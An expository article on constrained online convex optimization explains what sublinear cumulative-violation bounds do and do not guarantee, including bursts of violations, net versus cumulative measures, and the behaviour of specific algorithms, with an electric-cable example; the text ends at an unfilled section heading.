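# When violations can happen under a sublinear cumulative violation bound

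## What does an O(√T) violation bound promise?

Constrained online convex optimization is a branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms making repeated decisions under limits. In each round, the algorithm, called the learner, picks an action and only then finds out the action's loss and whether it broke that round's limit. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) mentions applications to online advertising under budgets, portfolios under risk limits, wireless networks under power limits and recommendation systems under fairness requirements.

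A learner that acts before it sees the rule will usually break it now and then. Theorists therefore prove that the total violation over T rounds is at most a constant times √T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average violation per round shrinks towards zero as T increases.

### The setting

For example, a controller might charge electric cars through one cable, setting a load between 0 and 10 megawatts every second. The cable's safe limit depends on heat and wind, and a sensor reports it at the end of each second. If the controller chose 7 megawatts and the limit was 6.5, the cable has already carried half a megawatt too much.

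In general, the learner picks an action x_t in round t from a known set of actions. The environment then reveals a loss function f_t and a constraint function g_t, and the action satisfies the constraint if g_t(x_t) ≤ 0. For the cable, the loss could be the demand the controller left unmet, and g_t(x) is the load x minus that second's limit. The theory makes no statistical assumptions. An adversary may choose both functions after seeing the action, so a proof covers every possible sequence of functions. The theory assumes that the functions are convex (bowl-shaped or straight), that their slope never exceeds some number G, and that no two actions are more than some distance D apart.

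The violation v_t is the amount by which the action breaks the constraint in round t, or zero if the constraint holds:

v_t = max(g_t(x_t), 0).

The cumulative violation V_T is the sum v_1 + … + v_T, where T is the number of rounds, called the horizon. M is the largest violation possible in one round.

Much of the theory also relies on the assumption that at least one fixed action satisfies the constraints of all T rounds. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, calls this common feasibility. The learner does not need to know which action that is. The assumption also implies that M ≤ GD, because every action lies within distance D of a safe one and the constraint function rises by at most G per unit of distance. For the cable, this bound is 10 megawatts.

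A controller that never sends any power never overloads the cable but is useless, so a violation bound comes with a bound on regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed action that satisfies every constraint. If the cable's limit falls to 4 megawatts in its worst second, the controller is compared with a constant load of at most 4 megawatts all year, even when the cable could carry more. Yu and colleagues themselves call this comparison restrictive, but Shie Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if the fixed action has to satisfy the constraints only in sum over all the rounds, no algorithm can guarantee that regret and violation both grow more slowly than T.

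### Cumulative and net violation

V_T counts only the rounds that break the constraint. Much of the literature uses a weaker quantity, the net violation, which sums the raw values g_t(x_t), so slack in one round can cancel excess in another. In an example from Aggarwal, the constraint values alternate between −1 and +1. After an even number of rounds T, the net violation is 0, but the cumulative violation is T/2 because half the rounds break the constraint by 1.

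Whether slack should count depends on what the constraint protects. A battery can store energy saved in one round and release it in the next, and a borrower can repay a credit line out of later savings. But a light load at dawn does not offset a cable overheating at noon. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) criticize the net measure on these grounds in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, arguing that results about it apply only where the constraint is cumulative by nature.

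Papers name these measures inconsistently, which can mislead readers. Yu and colleagues call the sum without cancellation "hard" violation. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, call it "positive" violation, and explain that under this measure a learner cannot make up for large early violations by playing very safely later. Aggarwal uses the abbreviation CCV for a net quantity, while most recent papers use it for the cumulative one. Even a claim of "no violation" can refer to the net sum. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011) by Mehrdad Mahdavi, Rong Jin and Tianbao Yang, which founded this line of work, presents an algorithm "without Violation of Constraints", but it proves that the sum of the constraint values ends at or below zero, so single rounds may still break the constraint.

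### What the √T means

A violation bound of O(√T) means that some constant C, which does not depend on T, satisfies

V_T ≤ C√T, and therefore V_T/T ≤ C/√T.

The right-hand side of the first inequality is the violation budget. It is an upper limit and not a forecast, and a run may well end with no violation at all. For the cable, suppose C is 10 megawatts:

| Rounds T | Length of the run | Budget C√T (megawatt-seconds) | Limit on the average, C/√T (megawatts) |
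|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 3.2 years | 100,000 | 0.001 |

The violation budget keeps growing, and the average violation per round falls only because the number of rounds grows faster. Reducing that average by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds.

Papers usually hide C inside the O, though it varies with the problem and matters as much to a user as the square root. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) proves a bound in which C is roughly the slope G of the constraints times the diameter D times a factor that depends on the dimension d (how many numbers make up one action). The product GD also limits M, so C is at least on the scale of the worst possible single round. In other results, C depends on quantities that may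 be unknown beforehand. Yu and colleagues cite an older bound, for constraints drawn at random, whose constant is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the margin by which some action satisfies the constraints on average. With a margin of a thousandth, that bound is a thousand times larger than with a margin of one.

A large C also makes the bound uninformative for longer. V_T can never exceed M·T, so C√T is a tighter limit only when T is larger than (C/M)². If C is fifty times M, the first 2,500 rounds could all have the largest possible violation without breaking the bound.

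A fixed-horizon bound limits the total violation to C√T at a single round T, which the designer knows in advance and often uses to tune the algorithm. An anytime bound limits the total to C√t at every round t simultaneously. Because cumulative violation never decreases, a fixed-horizon bound also limits the total at earlier rounds, but only loosely. With a horizon of a million rounds, it limits the total after the first 10,000 rounds to 1,000C, while an anytime bound with the same constant limits it to 100C.

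The standard way to turn the first kind into the second is the doubling trick, which runs the algorithm for 1 round, then restarts it for 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. The violation bounds for the separate runs add up to at most about 3.4 times C√t, which is still of order √t. Sarkar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, argues that repeated restarts perform poorly in practice and gives an algorithm that avoids them. At every round t, its regret is of order √t and its cumulative violation is of order √t up to logarithmic factors.

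### Why anyone settled for long-term bounds

The original motive for allowing violations was to save computing time. The classical method, online gradient descent, takes a small step that would have lowered the last loss and then projects, moving to the nearest permitted point. Projecting onto a box or a ball is easy, but when a long list of inequalities describes the permitted set, each projection is a heavy computation, and the learner needs one per round. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang proposed skipping this projection and requiring that the constraints, which were fully known to the learner, hold only in the long run.

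Later authors studied constraints that change from round to round and that the learner sees only after acting, as with the cable. A faster computer would not help with this problem, because the learner cannot project onto a set it has not seen. The two problems share their vocabulary and most of their techniques, but in the first the learner accepts violations to save computation, while in the second they happen because it does not know the current constraint when it acts. Bounds for one problem should not be quoted for the other, and those for the first are much better.

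### The bounds so far

For a fixed, known constraint, Mahdavi and colleagues achieved regret of order √T and net violation of order T^(3/4) in a 2012 journal paper. By 2021, Yi and colleagues had reduced the violation bound to order T^(1/4) with the same order of regret, even under the stricter cumulative measure.

Progress on constraints revealed late was slower, as a table in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) shows. In 2022, Hengquan Guo and colleagues still had a violation bound of order T^(3/4). In 2024, Abhishek Sinha and Rahul Vaze reached √T log T with an algorithm that needs only a simple projection per round. At a million rounds, the logarithm multiplies the bound by about 14.

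Two results of 2026 removed it. In March, Balasundaram and colleagues proved a bound of order T^(1/3) in the plane, where an action consists of two numbers, such as the loads on two cables. The total violation is at most 4GD·T^(1/3), which is 400GD at a million rounds. In May, Dhruv Sarkar and Abhishek Sinha proved a √T bound in any dimension. Both results are for the same algorithm, which takes a gradient step and projects onto the set of actions that satisfy all constraints seen so far, and both proofs use the geometry of how such a set can shrink. The algorithm's step size in round t depends on t and not on T, so the bound in the plane holds at every round. When the action is a single number, as with the one cable, the algorithm's total violation stays below a constant however long the run.

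The most recent improvement, from September 2026, reduces the constant C. In the analysis behind the May result, C could grow with the dimension d like d^(d/2). Sarkar and Chakrabartty use a different algorithm and reduce this factor to the order of √(d log d). For actions made of ten numbers (d = 10), the first expression is 100,000 and the second is about 5, so the earlier √T bound was correct in ten dimensions but close to useless. However, their algorithm needs the horizon T in advance because one of its settings depends on √T.

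How much further the order can fall is an open question. Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured in March that the simple algorithm's total violation might stay below a constant in the plane too. Their next paper, *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026), refuted this by constructing a sequence of losses and constraints on which the algorithm's violation grows at least like T^((d−1)/(2d)). That is T^(1/4) in the plane, and the exponent approaches one half as the dimension d grows. The result applies only to this algorithm. For algorithms in general, the best known lower bound on violation alongside √T regret is of order √d, which does not grow with T.

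A designer can also reduce violation by accepting more regret. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) does this with an adjustable exponent β. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dimension, the violation bound is of order T^(1−β), and the regret bound is of order T^β or √T, whichever is larger. With β = 3/4, the violation bound falls to T^(1/4) and the regret bound rises to T^(3/4).

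All these bounds for late constraints assume that the learner sees each constraint exactly after the round ends, but real sensors are noisy. Aggarwal proves that if the learner does not know the distribution of the measurement errors, no algorithm can keep both expected regret and expected cumulative violation growing more slowly than T. In his construction, where constraint values lie between −1 and 1, errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 make at least one of the two T/20 or more. The bound on net violation still holds with noise, but it is larger by a logarithmic factor. A designer with a noisy thermometer on the cable therefore cannot rely on the √T bounds above, unless it is enough for slack in some rounds to offset overloads in others.

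Even with a perfect sensor, T^(3/4), √T and T^(1/3) all bound the sum of violations over all T rounds. But on the hottest evening of the year, the cable's operator needs to know how large the violation can be in that single round.

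## How bad can one round be, and how long can a run of bad rounds last?

In any single round, including that evening's, an O(√T) bound can permit the largest violation possible. Violations are never negative, so none of them can exceed their sum:

v_t ≤ V_T ≤ C√T.

The violation v_t is also at most M. The bound allows a full violation, v_t = M, once C√T reaches M, which happens at T = (M/C)². If C were a tenth of M, that would be at T = 100. If C is as large as M, the bound allows a full violation even when T = 1. In the cable example with C = M = 10 megawatts, the controller could send 10 megawatts through a cable that can carry none.

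Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, pointed out that earlier work on long-term constraints did not bound the violation in a single step. They proved such a bound for their algorithm when the constraint is fixed and known, but the bound depends on how the algorithm updates its actions and does not follow from a limit on cumulative violation.

### A few large violations or many small ones

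The bound does limit how many rounds can be bad. Let N(ε) be the number of rounds whose violation is at least ε. Together these rounds add at least ε·N(ε) to the total, so

N(ε) ≤ C√T/ε.

Suppose that T is a million and that C and M both equal 1, which makes the violation budget 1,000. For the cable, one unit is 10 megawatts and the run lasts 12 days. Each row of this table uses up the whole budget:

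| Violation in each bad round | Number of bad rounds | On the cable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 megawatts too much for 17 minutes |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 megawatt too much for 2.8 hours |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10 kilowatts too much for all 12 days |

The three runs have the same total and average violation, so the bound doesn't distinguish between them. It allows a violation of C/√T, here 0.001, in every round, so it limits the number of violations only for sizes above that.

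Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, make the same criticism of regret bounds, which also limit only a sum. In their example, a learning algorithm that chooses drug treatments can have equally low regret whether a few patients have severe complications or many have minor side effects, and a hospital would want to know which.

Yuan and Lamperski add up the squares of the violations, which separates these cases. The sum is 1,000 in the first row of the table, 100 in the second and 1 in the third. For a fixed, known constraint, their algorithm keeps this sum at order √T. But a full violation, of size 1, has a square of 1, so a limit of √T still permits 1,000 full violations in a million rounds. Rearranging the rounds does not change the sum of squares either.

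The algorithm and the constraints it receives determine which row is closest to a real run. The sequence that Balasundaram and colleagues built for their lower bound resembles the last row in that all its violations are small. In the plane, each violation is of order 1/√T, roughly a thousandth when T is a million rounds, and the total builds up because there are many of them.

### Arrangements under a fixed-horizon bound

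A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If a fixed-horizon bound permits one sequence of violations, it permits every rearrangement of that sequence. The 1,000 full violations in the first row of the table could therefore fall

- in rounds 1 to 1,000, with none afterwards;
- in one burst in the middle, from round 500,001 to round 501,000;
- in ten bursts, each filling the last 100 rounds of a stretch of 100,000;
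- in the last 1,000 rounds, after 999,000 rounds without a violation.

The bound permits violations in any 1,000 of a million rounds, and the number of ways to choose those rounds has 3,433 digits. It therefore gives no reason to assume, as is natural, that the learner makes its mistakes early and then knows the constraint.

In general, a burst of full violations can last C√T/M rounds. As the horizon grows, the burst gets longer but takes up a smaller share of the run. With C = M, the cable could have a burst of 100 seconds in a run of 2.8 hours, 17 minutes in 12 days, or 2.8 hours in 3.2 years. A designer who lengthens the horizon to get a smaller average also lengthens the worst burst that the bound permits. A burst of violations half as large can last twice as long.

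These figures assume a small constant. Sinha and Vaze, in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024), state theirs in full:

V_T ≤ 4GD·ln(2(1 + 2T))·√T.

For a million rounds, the right-hand side is about 61,000·GD. If M equals GD, the theorem permits about 61,000 full violations in a row, which is about 17 hours on the cable. For horizons below about 1,100 rounds, it permits a full violation in every round.

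The regret bound does not exclude such bursts, even if the learner also runs up losses during them. An algorithm can satisfy both bounds and still have a burst at any chosen time. The construction starts with an algorithm whose regret and violation are both of order √T on every sequence of functions. For a block of √T rounds, the modified algorithm plays a fixed bad action, such as full load on the cable, while the original keeps running in the background on the functions revealed. Each of these rounds raises the loss by at most GD and the violation by at most M, so the block adds at most GD√T to the regret and M√T to the violation. Both are still of order √T, with larger constants. The construction is artificial, but a theorem that gives only the two orders holds for the modified algorithm as well as for the original.

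### Arrangements under an anytime bound

An anytime bound excludes some of these arrangements, because the total has to stay below C√t after every round t. Suppose that s rounds pass without a violation and that L full violations then follow in a row. The total is now M·L after s + L rounds, so the bound requires

M·L ≤ C√(s + L).

For a burst that starts in round 1, s is zero and L can be at most (C/M)². That is a single round if C equals M. For a burst after a long clean record, the longest permitted length is approximately

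L ≈ (C/M)·√s + ½(C/M)².

With C = M and a million clean rounds, this comes to 1,000 rounds. The burst can be as long as under a fixed-horizon bound, provided that it comes late. Applied to the four arrangements above, the anytime bound with C = M = 1 gives:

| Where the 1,000 full violations fall | Does the anytime bound permit it? |
|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 1,000 | No, the total is already too high in round 2 |
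| Rounds 500,001 to 501,000 | No, a burst that starts there can last 707 rounds |
| The last 100 rounds of every 100,000 | Yes |
| Rounds 999,001 to 1,000,000 | Yes |

An anytime bound thus limits early violations more tightly than late ones. Under the bound, a clean record is unused budget that never expires, so the longer the cable has gone without an overload, the longer the next overload can be. Engineers usually count a long clean record in a system's favour, and there may be good statistical reasons to do so, but the bound itself does not provide one.

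Once a burst brings the cumulative violation up to the anytime bound C√t, another violation of the full size M cannot occur until C√t has grown by M. If C = M and t is one million, the next one can come 2,001 rounds later at the earliest. This wait grows roughly in proportion to √t, and smaller violations can resume sooner.

The constants matter even more here than for a fixed horizon. Sarkar and Sinha's 2025 anytime theorem has three logarithmic factors and a leading constant of 8GD. At a million rounds, the bound is about 1.73 million times GD, although the total can never exceed a million times GD. The bound falls below the trivial limit of GD per round only after about 4.1 million rounds. If M equals GD, the bound is therefore consistent with the controller fully overloading the cable in every second of the first 47 days. This is a weakness of the proved bound and isn't evidence that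 the algorithm behaves this badly.

A bound with a smaller exponent and constant allows much shorter runs of bad rounds. Balasundaram and colleagues proved a bound of 4GD·t^(1/3) in the plane. With M = GD, this bound allows at most 8 full violations in a row from the start, and about 400 after a million rounds without violations.

### Bursts that never stop

In an endless run, bursts of violations can keep getting longer under an anytime bound. For example, the k-th burst can end at round 4^k and last C·2^(k−1)/M rounds, with a full violation in each of those rounds and none between bursts. If C equals M, the bursts fill round 4, rounds 15 and 16, rounds 61 to 64, and so on.

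The total after the k-th burst is

V_t = C(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1)) = C(2^k − 1), where t = 4^k.

At that round the bound is C√(4^k) = C·2^k, so the total is just below it. The earlier rounds of the burst also satisfy the bound. Going back one round lowers the total by M and lowers C√t by less than M, so the last round of a burst is the tightest. Between bursts, the total stays the same while the bound grows. Hence V_t ≤ C√t at every round. (If C is larger than M, the series should begin at a k with 2^k ≥ C/M, so that the first burst fits. Lengths that are not whole numbers can be rounded down.)

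For the cable with C = M, the bursts look like this:

| Burst | Ends at round | Time since the start | Length | Average violation so far, as a share of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 16 seconds | 0.03 |
| 10th | 1,048,576 | 12 days | 8.5 minutes | 0.001 |
| 15th | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years | 4.6 hours | 0.00003 |

Each burst is twice as long as the one before, but the average still tends to zero because the violation-free stretches between bursts grow about fourfold each time. An operator who plotted only the running average would see it fall over the long run even as the bursts got longer.

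The same result holds beyond square-root bounds. Dann and colleagues prove a general version for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns over many episodes of trial and error. They define regret as the sum of each episode's shortfall from the best possible result. For any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, some algorithm satisfies the bound on some problem and still makes infinitely many mistakes of a fixed size. A shortfall is never negative, so the argument applies equally to cumulative violation.

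In the proof, L(k) is the regret bound after k episodes and ε is the regret from one mistake. The constructed algorithm acts optimally except in episodes where L(k)/ε reaches or passes a whole number. After k episodes it has made at most L(k)/ε mistakes, so its total regret is at most L(k) and the bound holds. Since L(k) grows without limit, L(k)/ε passes infinitely many whole numbers, and the algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes. With L(k) = √k and ε = 1, the mistakes occur in the episodes numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers. Dann and colleagues conclude that an algorithm with the best possible regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. They propose a stronger guarantee, called Uniform-PAC, that limits the number of mistakes of every size.

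Even a logarithmic bound allows full violations to keep occurring forever, though they become extremely rare. Sarkar and Chakrabartty prove a violation bound of order log T for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. If the bound were M·ln T, the same construction would put full violations in rounds 3, 8, 21, 55 and so on, with 13 in the first million rounds and 20 in the first billion.

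If the bound stops growing, so that V_T ≤ K for every T, full violations eventually stop. An endless run contains at most K/M of them and at most K/ε violations of size ε or more.

For the one cable, the algorithm that projects onto all constraints seen so far has such a bound. The algorithm never sends more than the lowest limit it has seen, so if it overloads the cable by v megawatts, the new limit is at least v megawatts below the previous lowest. Each overload therefore lowers the algorithm's ceiling by at least the size of the overload. The ceiling starts at 10 megawatts and cannot fall below zero, so all overloads together come to at most 10 megawatt-seconds, however long the cable runs.

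However, the constant does not determine when the overloads happen. Suppose the limit stays at 8 megawatts or more for five years and then drops to 2 one evening. A controller that was sending 8 megawatts overloads the cable by 6, and the bound still holds. The operator could rule out further overloads only after past ones had used up the whole 10 megawatt-seconds, however many years had passed without one.

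### Net violation permits much more

These limits all apply to the cumulative violation. Under a bound on the net violation, the number of bad rounds can grow in proportion to T, as in Aggarwal's alternating example. For the cable, suppose the limit is always 5 megawatts and the controller alternates between 0 and 10 megawatts every second. Each overload is as large as possible, and the slack from the previous second cancels it. Over a million seconds, the cable is overloaded for 500,000 seconds, compared with 1,000 under a cumulative bound with C = M.

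The violations can also come in a single burst. If the controller sends nothing for the first 500,000 seconds and 10 megawatts for the next 500,000, the burst lasts almost six days. An anytime bound on the net violation would not exclude this burst either, because the net sum is never positive.

The largest slack available in a safe round, S, limits how much violation can be cancelled. Full violations of size M can make up a share S/(S + M) of all rounds while the net sum stays at zero. The share is one half when S = M and nine tenths when S = 9M. It falls to about 1% when S = M/100, which is still 9,900 full violations in a million rounds.

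Some results described as having no violation still allow violations in individual rounds. *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Long-term Constraints* (Jenatton, Huang and Archambeau, 2015) proves regret of order T^(2/3) with "no constraint violations" for a fixed, known constraint, under an extra condition on its slope. Here, "no constraint violations" means only that the sum of the values g(x_t) is at most zero.

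They bring the net violation to zero or below by tightening the constraint. Their basic algorithm has a net violation of order T^(1−β/2), where β is adjustable between 0 and 1. They run it on the stricter constraint g(x) + γ ≤ 0, with a safety margin γ of order T^(−β/2). The old bound now applies to the sum of g(x_t) + γ, which exceeds the sum of g(x_t) by γT. With the right constant in γ, the term γT cancels the bound, so the sum of g(x_t) is at or below zero. The best choice is β = 2/3, which makes the margin of order T^(−1/3), or about a hundredth for a million rounds. This guarantee covers only the sum, so any single round can still exceed the constraint by M if other rounds have enough slack.

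Jenatton and colleagues explicitly define long-term constraints as ones that the learner may violate in intermediate rounds. Their examples fit this definition: an advertisement that should use up its budget over its lifetime, and wireless devices with a limit on average power. It would be a mistake to read "no constraint violations" as a guarantee that a cable will stay within its limit in every round.

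Cancellation also occurred in a small simulation by Yuan and Lamperski. The algorithm of Mahdavi and colleagues, whose proof covers only the net sum, swung back and forth across the constraint boundary.

Theorems in the same paper can bound different sums, so a reader has to check which sum each one covers. Yu and colleagues have one algorithm with a bound on the net violation and another with a bound on the cumulative violation, both for constraints that an adversary chooses. Stradi and colleagues bound the sum without cancellation when the constraints are drawn at random, but only the net sum when an adversary chooses them.

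### A round drawn at random

An O(√T) bound on cumulative violation does give one guarantee about a single round. Draw a round number τ at random, with every round from 1 to T equally likely and without regard to anything that happens in the run. The expected violation in round τ is the average over all rounds:

E[v_τ] = V_T/T ≤ C/√T.

Dividing the counting bound by T likewise shows that the probability of a violation of ε or more in round τ is at most C/(ε√T). For a million rounds with C = M = 1, the expected violation in round τ and the probability of a full violation are each at most 0.001. These bounds hold for all the arrangements above that satisfy the cumulative bound, including a burst in the last 1,000 rounds. They hold even against an adversary who reacts to every action, as long as the adversary does not know τ.

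An inspector who visits the cable at random times therefore has a limited guarantee. If the million seconds include a 1,000-second burst, 100 random visits have a 90% chance of missing it. It takes about 3,000 visits to have a 95% chance of catching it.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the round is drawn at random from only part of the run. If that part is W rounds long, the drawn round's expected violation is at most C√T/W, because all the violation the bound allows may fall within those rounds. With the numbers above, this limit is 0.01 for a stretch of 100,000 rounds. For 1,000 rounds it is 1, the largest violation possible, so the bound gives no information about a random second in a particular quarter of an hour.

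It also doesn't cover a round that someone picks for a reason connected with the run. The operator asks about the hottest evening because heat lowers the cable's limit, which makes an overload more likely. The expected violation in such a round can be as high as M, whatever the average over the year, and each megawatt of overload may also do more harm.

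## When do the violations of actual algorithms fall?

A bound may permit all these sequences, but an algorithm need not produce any of them. When its violations occur depends on its update rule and on the losses and constraints it is given. For several well-known rules, a short calculation gives the timing.

### Slow starts

Many algorithms update the action by gradient steps, usually with a step size of D/(G√T). Since no slope exceeds G, the action moves by at most D/√T per round. A much larger step size would raise the regret bound above order √T.

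Suppose that such a learner starts at distance D from the safe set (the actions that satisfy the constraint), and that the constraint function is G times the distance to this set. Even if every step leads straight towards the safe set, the violation in round t is

v_t = GD·(1 − (t − 1)/√T),

and the learner needs √T rounds to arrive. The total is GD(√T + 1)/2, or about GD√T/2. This early cluster is already of order √T, so it uses up the violation budget up to a constant factor, even if no violation ever follows. In a run of a million rounds, it lasts 1,000 rounds and adds about 500·GD.

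On the cable, D is 10 megawatts and G is 1, so the load changes by at most 0.01 megawatts per second. If the controller starts at 10 megawatts and the limit is always 2, the overload lasts 800 seconds and adds about 3,200 megawatt-seconds.

A designer who knows a safe action, such as zero load, can start there and avoid this cluster. However, the controller is just as slow to return within the limit after any sudden tightening of the constraint. If the limit stays at 8 megawatts for eleven days and then drops to 2, a controller that was sending 8 megawatts takes 600 seconds to come down.

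### Penalties that overshoot

Many algorithms for long-term constraints never project onto the safe set. Instead they add a penalty to the loss, equal to the constraint function times a weight μ_t called the multiplier. In the algorithm of Mahdavi and colleagues, as Yuan and Lamperski restate it, each round has two updates:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η(∇f_t(x_t) + μ_t∇g(x_t))

μ_{t+1} = μ_t + η(g(x_t) − σημ_t)

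∇ denotes the slope, η is a step size of order 1/√T and σ is a constant. The algorithm moves the action back if it leaves a fixed ball, and replaces a negative multiplier with zero. The multiplier rises in rounds that break the constraint and falls in rounds with slack. The term with σ also shrinks the multiplier slightly in every round.

The multiplier grows only after violations, so the correction comes late. Suppose the cable's limit is always 5 megawatts and every extra megawatt lowers the loss by 1, with T = 1,000,000, η = 0.001 and σ = 1. The controller starts at 5 megawatts with a multiplier of zero.

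With no penalty, the load rises above the limit, and every second above it raises the multiplier. After 26 minutes the multiplier reaches 1, where the penalty for another megawatt equals the gain. The load stops rising, but by now it is 6 megawatts. Since this is still over the limit, the multiplier keeps growing and the load falls. When the load is back at 5 megawatts, the multiplier is about 2, twice what would hold it there, so the load continues down to 4. Below the limit the multiplier shrinks again, and after an hour and three quarters the cycle starts over. To a close approximation,

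x_t = 5 + sin(t/1000) and μ_t = 1 − cos(t/1000).

With σ = 1 the swings keep their size for the whole run, and with σ = 2 they are still at 61% of their original size after a million rounds. In 12 days, the cable has 159 overloads of 52 minutes each. The cumulative violation is about 318,000 megawatt-seconds and grows in proportion to T. The regret is zero or less, and the net violation stays below 3,000 because the slack between overloads cancels them. This pattern is a slow version of Aggarwal's alternating example.

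The algorithm of Mahdavi and colleagues also produced the swings in Yuan and Lamperski's simulation. Each action was a pair of numbers, the constraint was |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, and each round had a linear loss with a random direction. Over 8,000 rounds, the version by Jenatton and colleagues, which uses separate step sizes for the action and the multiplier, violated the constraint most of the time, and this helped lower its regret. In runs of up to 20,000 rounds, averaged over ten random sequences, the algorithm of Mahdavi and colleagues had a very high cumulative violation but a very small net violation.

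Yuan and Lamperski's own algorithm follows the boundary closely in the same simulation. It counts only the positive part of the constraint function and sets the multiplier from the current violation instead of accumulating past ones, so the correction has its full strength in the next round. With the settings from their experiments and a single constraint of slope G, the action moves half the remaining distance back to the safe set each round. A controller that starts at 10 megawatts under a limit of 2 has overloads of roughly 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on. These total about 16 megawatt-seconds, compared with the 3,200 added by the slow start above.

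If the loss always falls as load rises, a small violation remains. The pull toward more load and the correction balance at about 0.6 kilowatts above the limit, and the load stays there every second. Over 12 days this adds about 630 megawatt-seconds to the total violation. The algorithm therefore has a few large violations at the start and tiny ones afterwards.

Their other experiments are consistent with this pattern. In a matrix approximation problem, the algorithm's cumulative violation soon almost stopped growing. In a power-dispatch problem with three generators and real demand data at five-minute intervals, the older algorithms exceeded an emissions limit substantially, while the new one's violations were much smaller in each time step.

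Multipliers also lag when the constraint changes. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in choosing the multiplier's step size. A large step size makes the multiplier overshoot, while a small one prolongs violations after the constraint tightens, because the multiplier first has to grow. If the limit follows a daily pattern, an ordinary multiplier method lags in every cycle.

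Their algorithm records the multiplier's usual values over the cycle and uses them to raise the multiplier before the tight hours begin. In experiments that included electricity scheduling and transformer loads, it reduced cumulative violation by up to 53% on real data. Violations in the worst single rounds may have fallen by more or less than that.

When the constraint jumps without warning, the algorithm resets the multiplier to zero. This helps if the limit has risen, because an old, large multiplier would keep the load unnecessarily low. If the limit has fallen, the reset removes the penalty just as the overload begins, and the multiplier has to grow again from zero.

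### Penalties that start too small

The 2024 algorithm of Sinha and Vaze has a bound on cumulative violation, which rules out endless swings of this kind. It keeps a running total Q of all past violations, divided by 2GD, and weights the constraint by λe^(λQ) relative to the loss. Their bound corresponds to λ = 1/(2√T). The weight never decreases, but it starts at λ, which is 1/2,000 for a million rounds, so the constraint has little influence at first.

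Suppose that the loss pulls the action outwards with slope G and that the constraint also has slope G. The constraint outweighs the loss only once its weight reaches 1, which happens when Q = 2√T·ln(2√T). By then the cumulative violation is

4GD·√T·ln(2√T).

For a million rounds this is about 30,400·GD, half the theorem's bound. Until then, the action stays at the far end of its range.

On a cable with a constant limit of 5 megawatts, where each extra megawatt lowers the loss by 1, the controller reaches 10 megawatts within seconds and stays there for 17 hours. It then drops close to the limit in about half an hour and remains there. Nearly all of the violation in the 12-day run occurs on the first day.

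This algorithm's violation can therefore grow as fast as its bound, including the logarithm. Balasundaram and colleagues report that Vaze and Sinha (2025), in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, had already shown this with a one-dimensional sequence that forces a violation of order √T log T. Balasundaram and colleagues say this happens because the algorithm ignores the shape of the safe sets it has seen. The cable calculation gives the same growth with a fixed loss and a fixed limit.

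The burst comes first in this example only because the limit matters from the start. If the limit is 10 megawatts for the first week, there are no violations and Q stays at zero. When the limit then drops to 5, the 17 hours of overload still occur, because Q did not grow during that week. Later drops cause shorter overloads because the weight is already large.

The anytime algorithm in Sarkar's 2025 paper uses a similar weight that also depends on the round number. With its published parameters, the same calculation gives an overload of 5 megawatts for about two weeks. This is well within the proved bound, which permits 47 days of full overload, but it is still a poor result. A faster-growing weight would shorten the overload, but both regret proofs rely on λ being small.

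### Restarts

The doubling trick restarts a fixed-horizon algorithm at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on. If each run starts from the original action with no memory of earlier rounds, the early violations recur in each run, and they last longer each time because the horizon is longer.

The table shows this for the cable. Its third column is for a learner that starts at distance D from the safe set and moves in steps of D divided by the square root of the run's length. The fourth column is for Sinha and Vaze's algorithm under a constant limit of 5 megawatts.

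| Restart at round | Time since the start | Overload after a slow start | Overload with a penalty that starts too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 12 days | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
| 4,194,304 | 49 days | 34 minutes | 38 hours |
| 16,777,216 | 194 days | 68 minutes | 82 hours |

A standard technique, not just an artificial construction, can therefore produce ever-longer bursts of violations with ever-longer gaps between them. Keeping the last action at each restart would remove the slow start, but it would not help with Sinha and Vaze's algorithm, because the restart also resets Q to zero and the loss then drives the load up again.

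These bursts are at least predictable, because an operator can calculate every restart time in advance. The operator can then supervise the system more closely at those times or schedule the restarts for periods of low load.

Sarkar compared the anytime algorithm, which never restarts, with Sinha and Vaze's algorithm in its original form and with the doubling trick. The learner chose routes through a network of 191 nodes and 1,200 links for 1,600 rounds, with delay as the loss and a constraint on bandwidth. The anytime algorithm had the lowest regret and violation, and the version with restarts performed worst. This result is consistent with the two-week overload above, which depends on a loss that always opposes the constraint at full strength. Sarkar also cites earlier work in which restarts caused large jumps in the learner's decisions.

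### Gradient step plus projection

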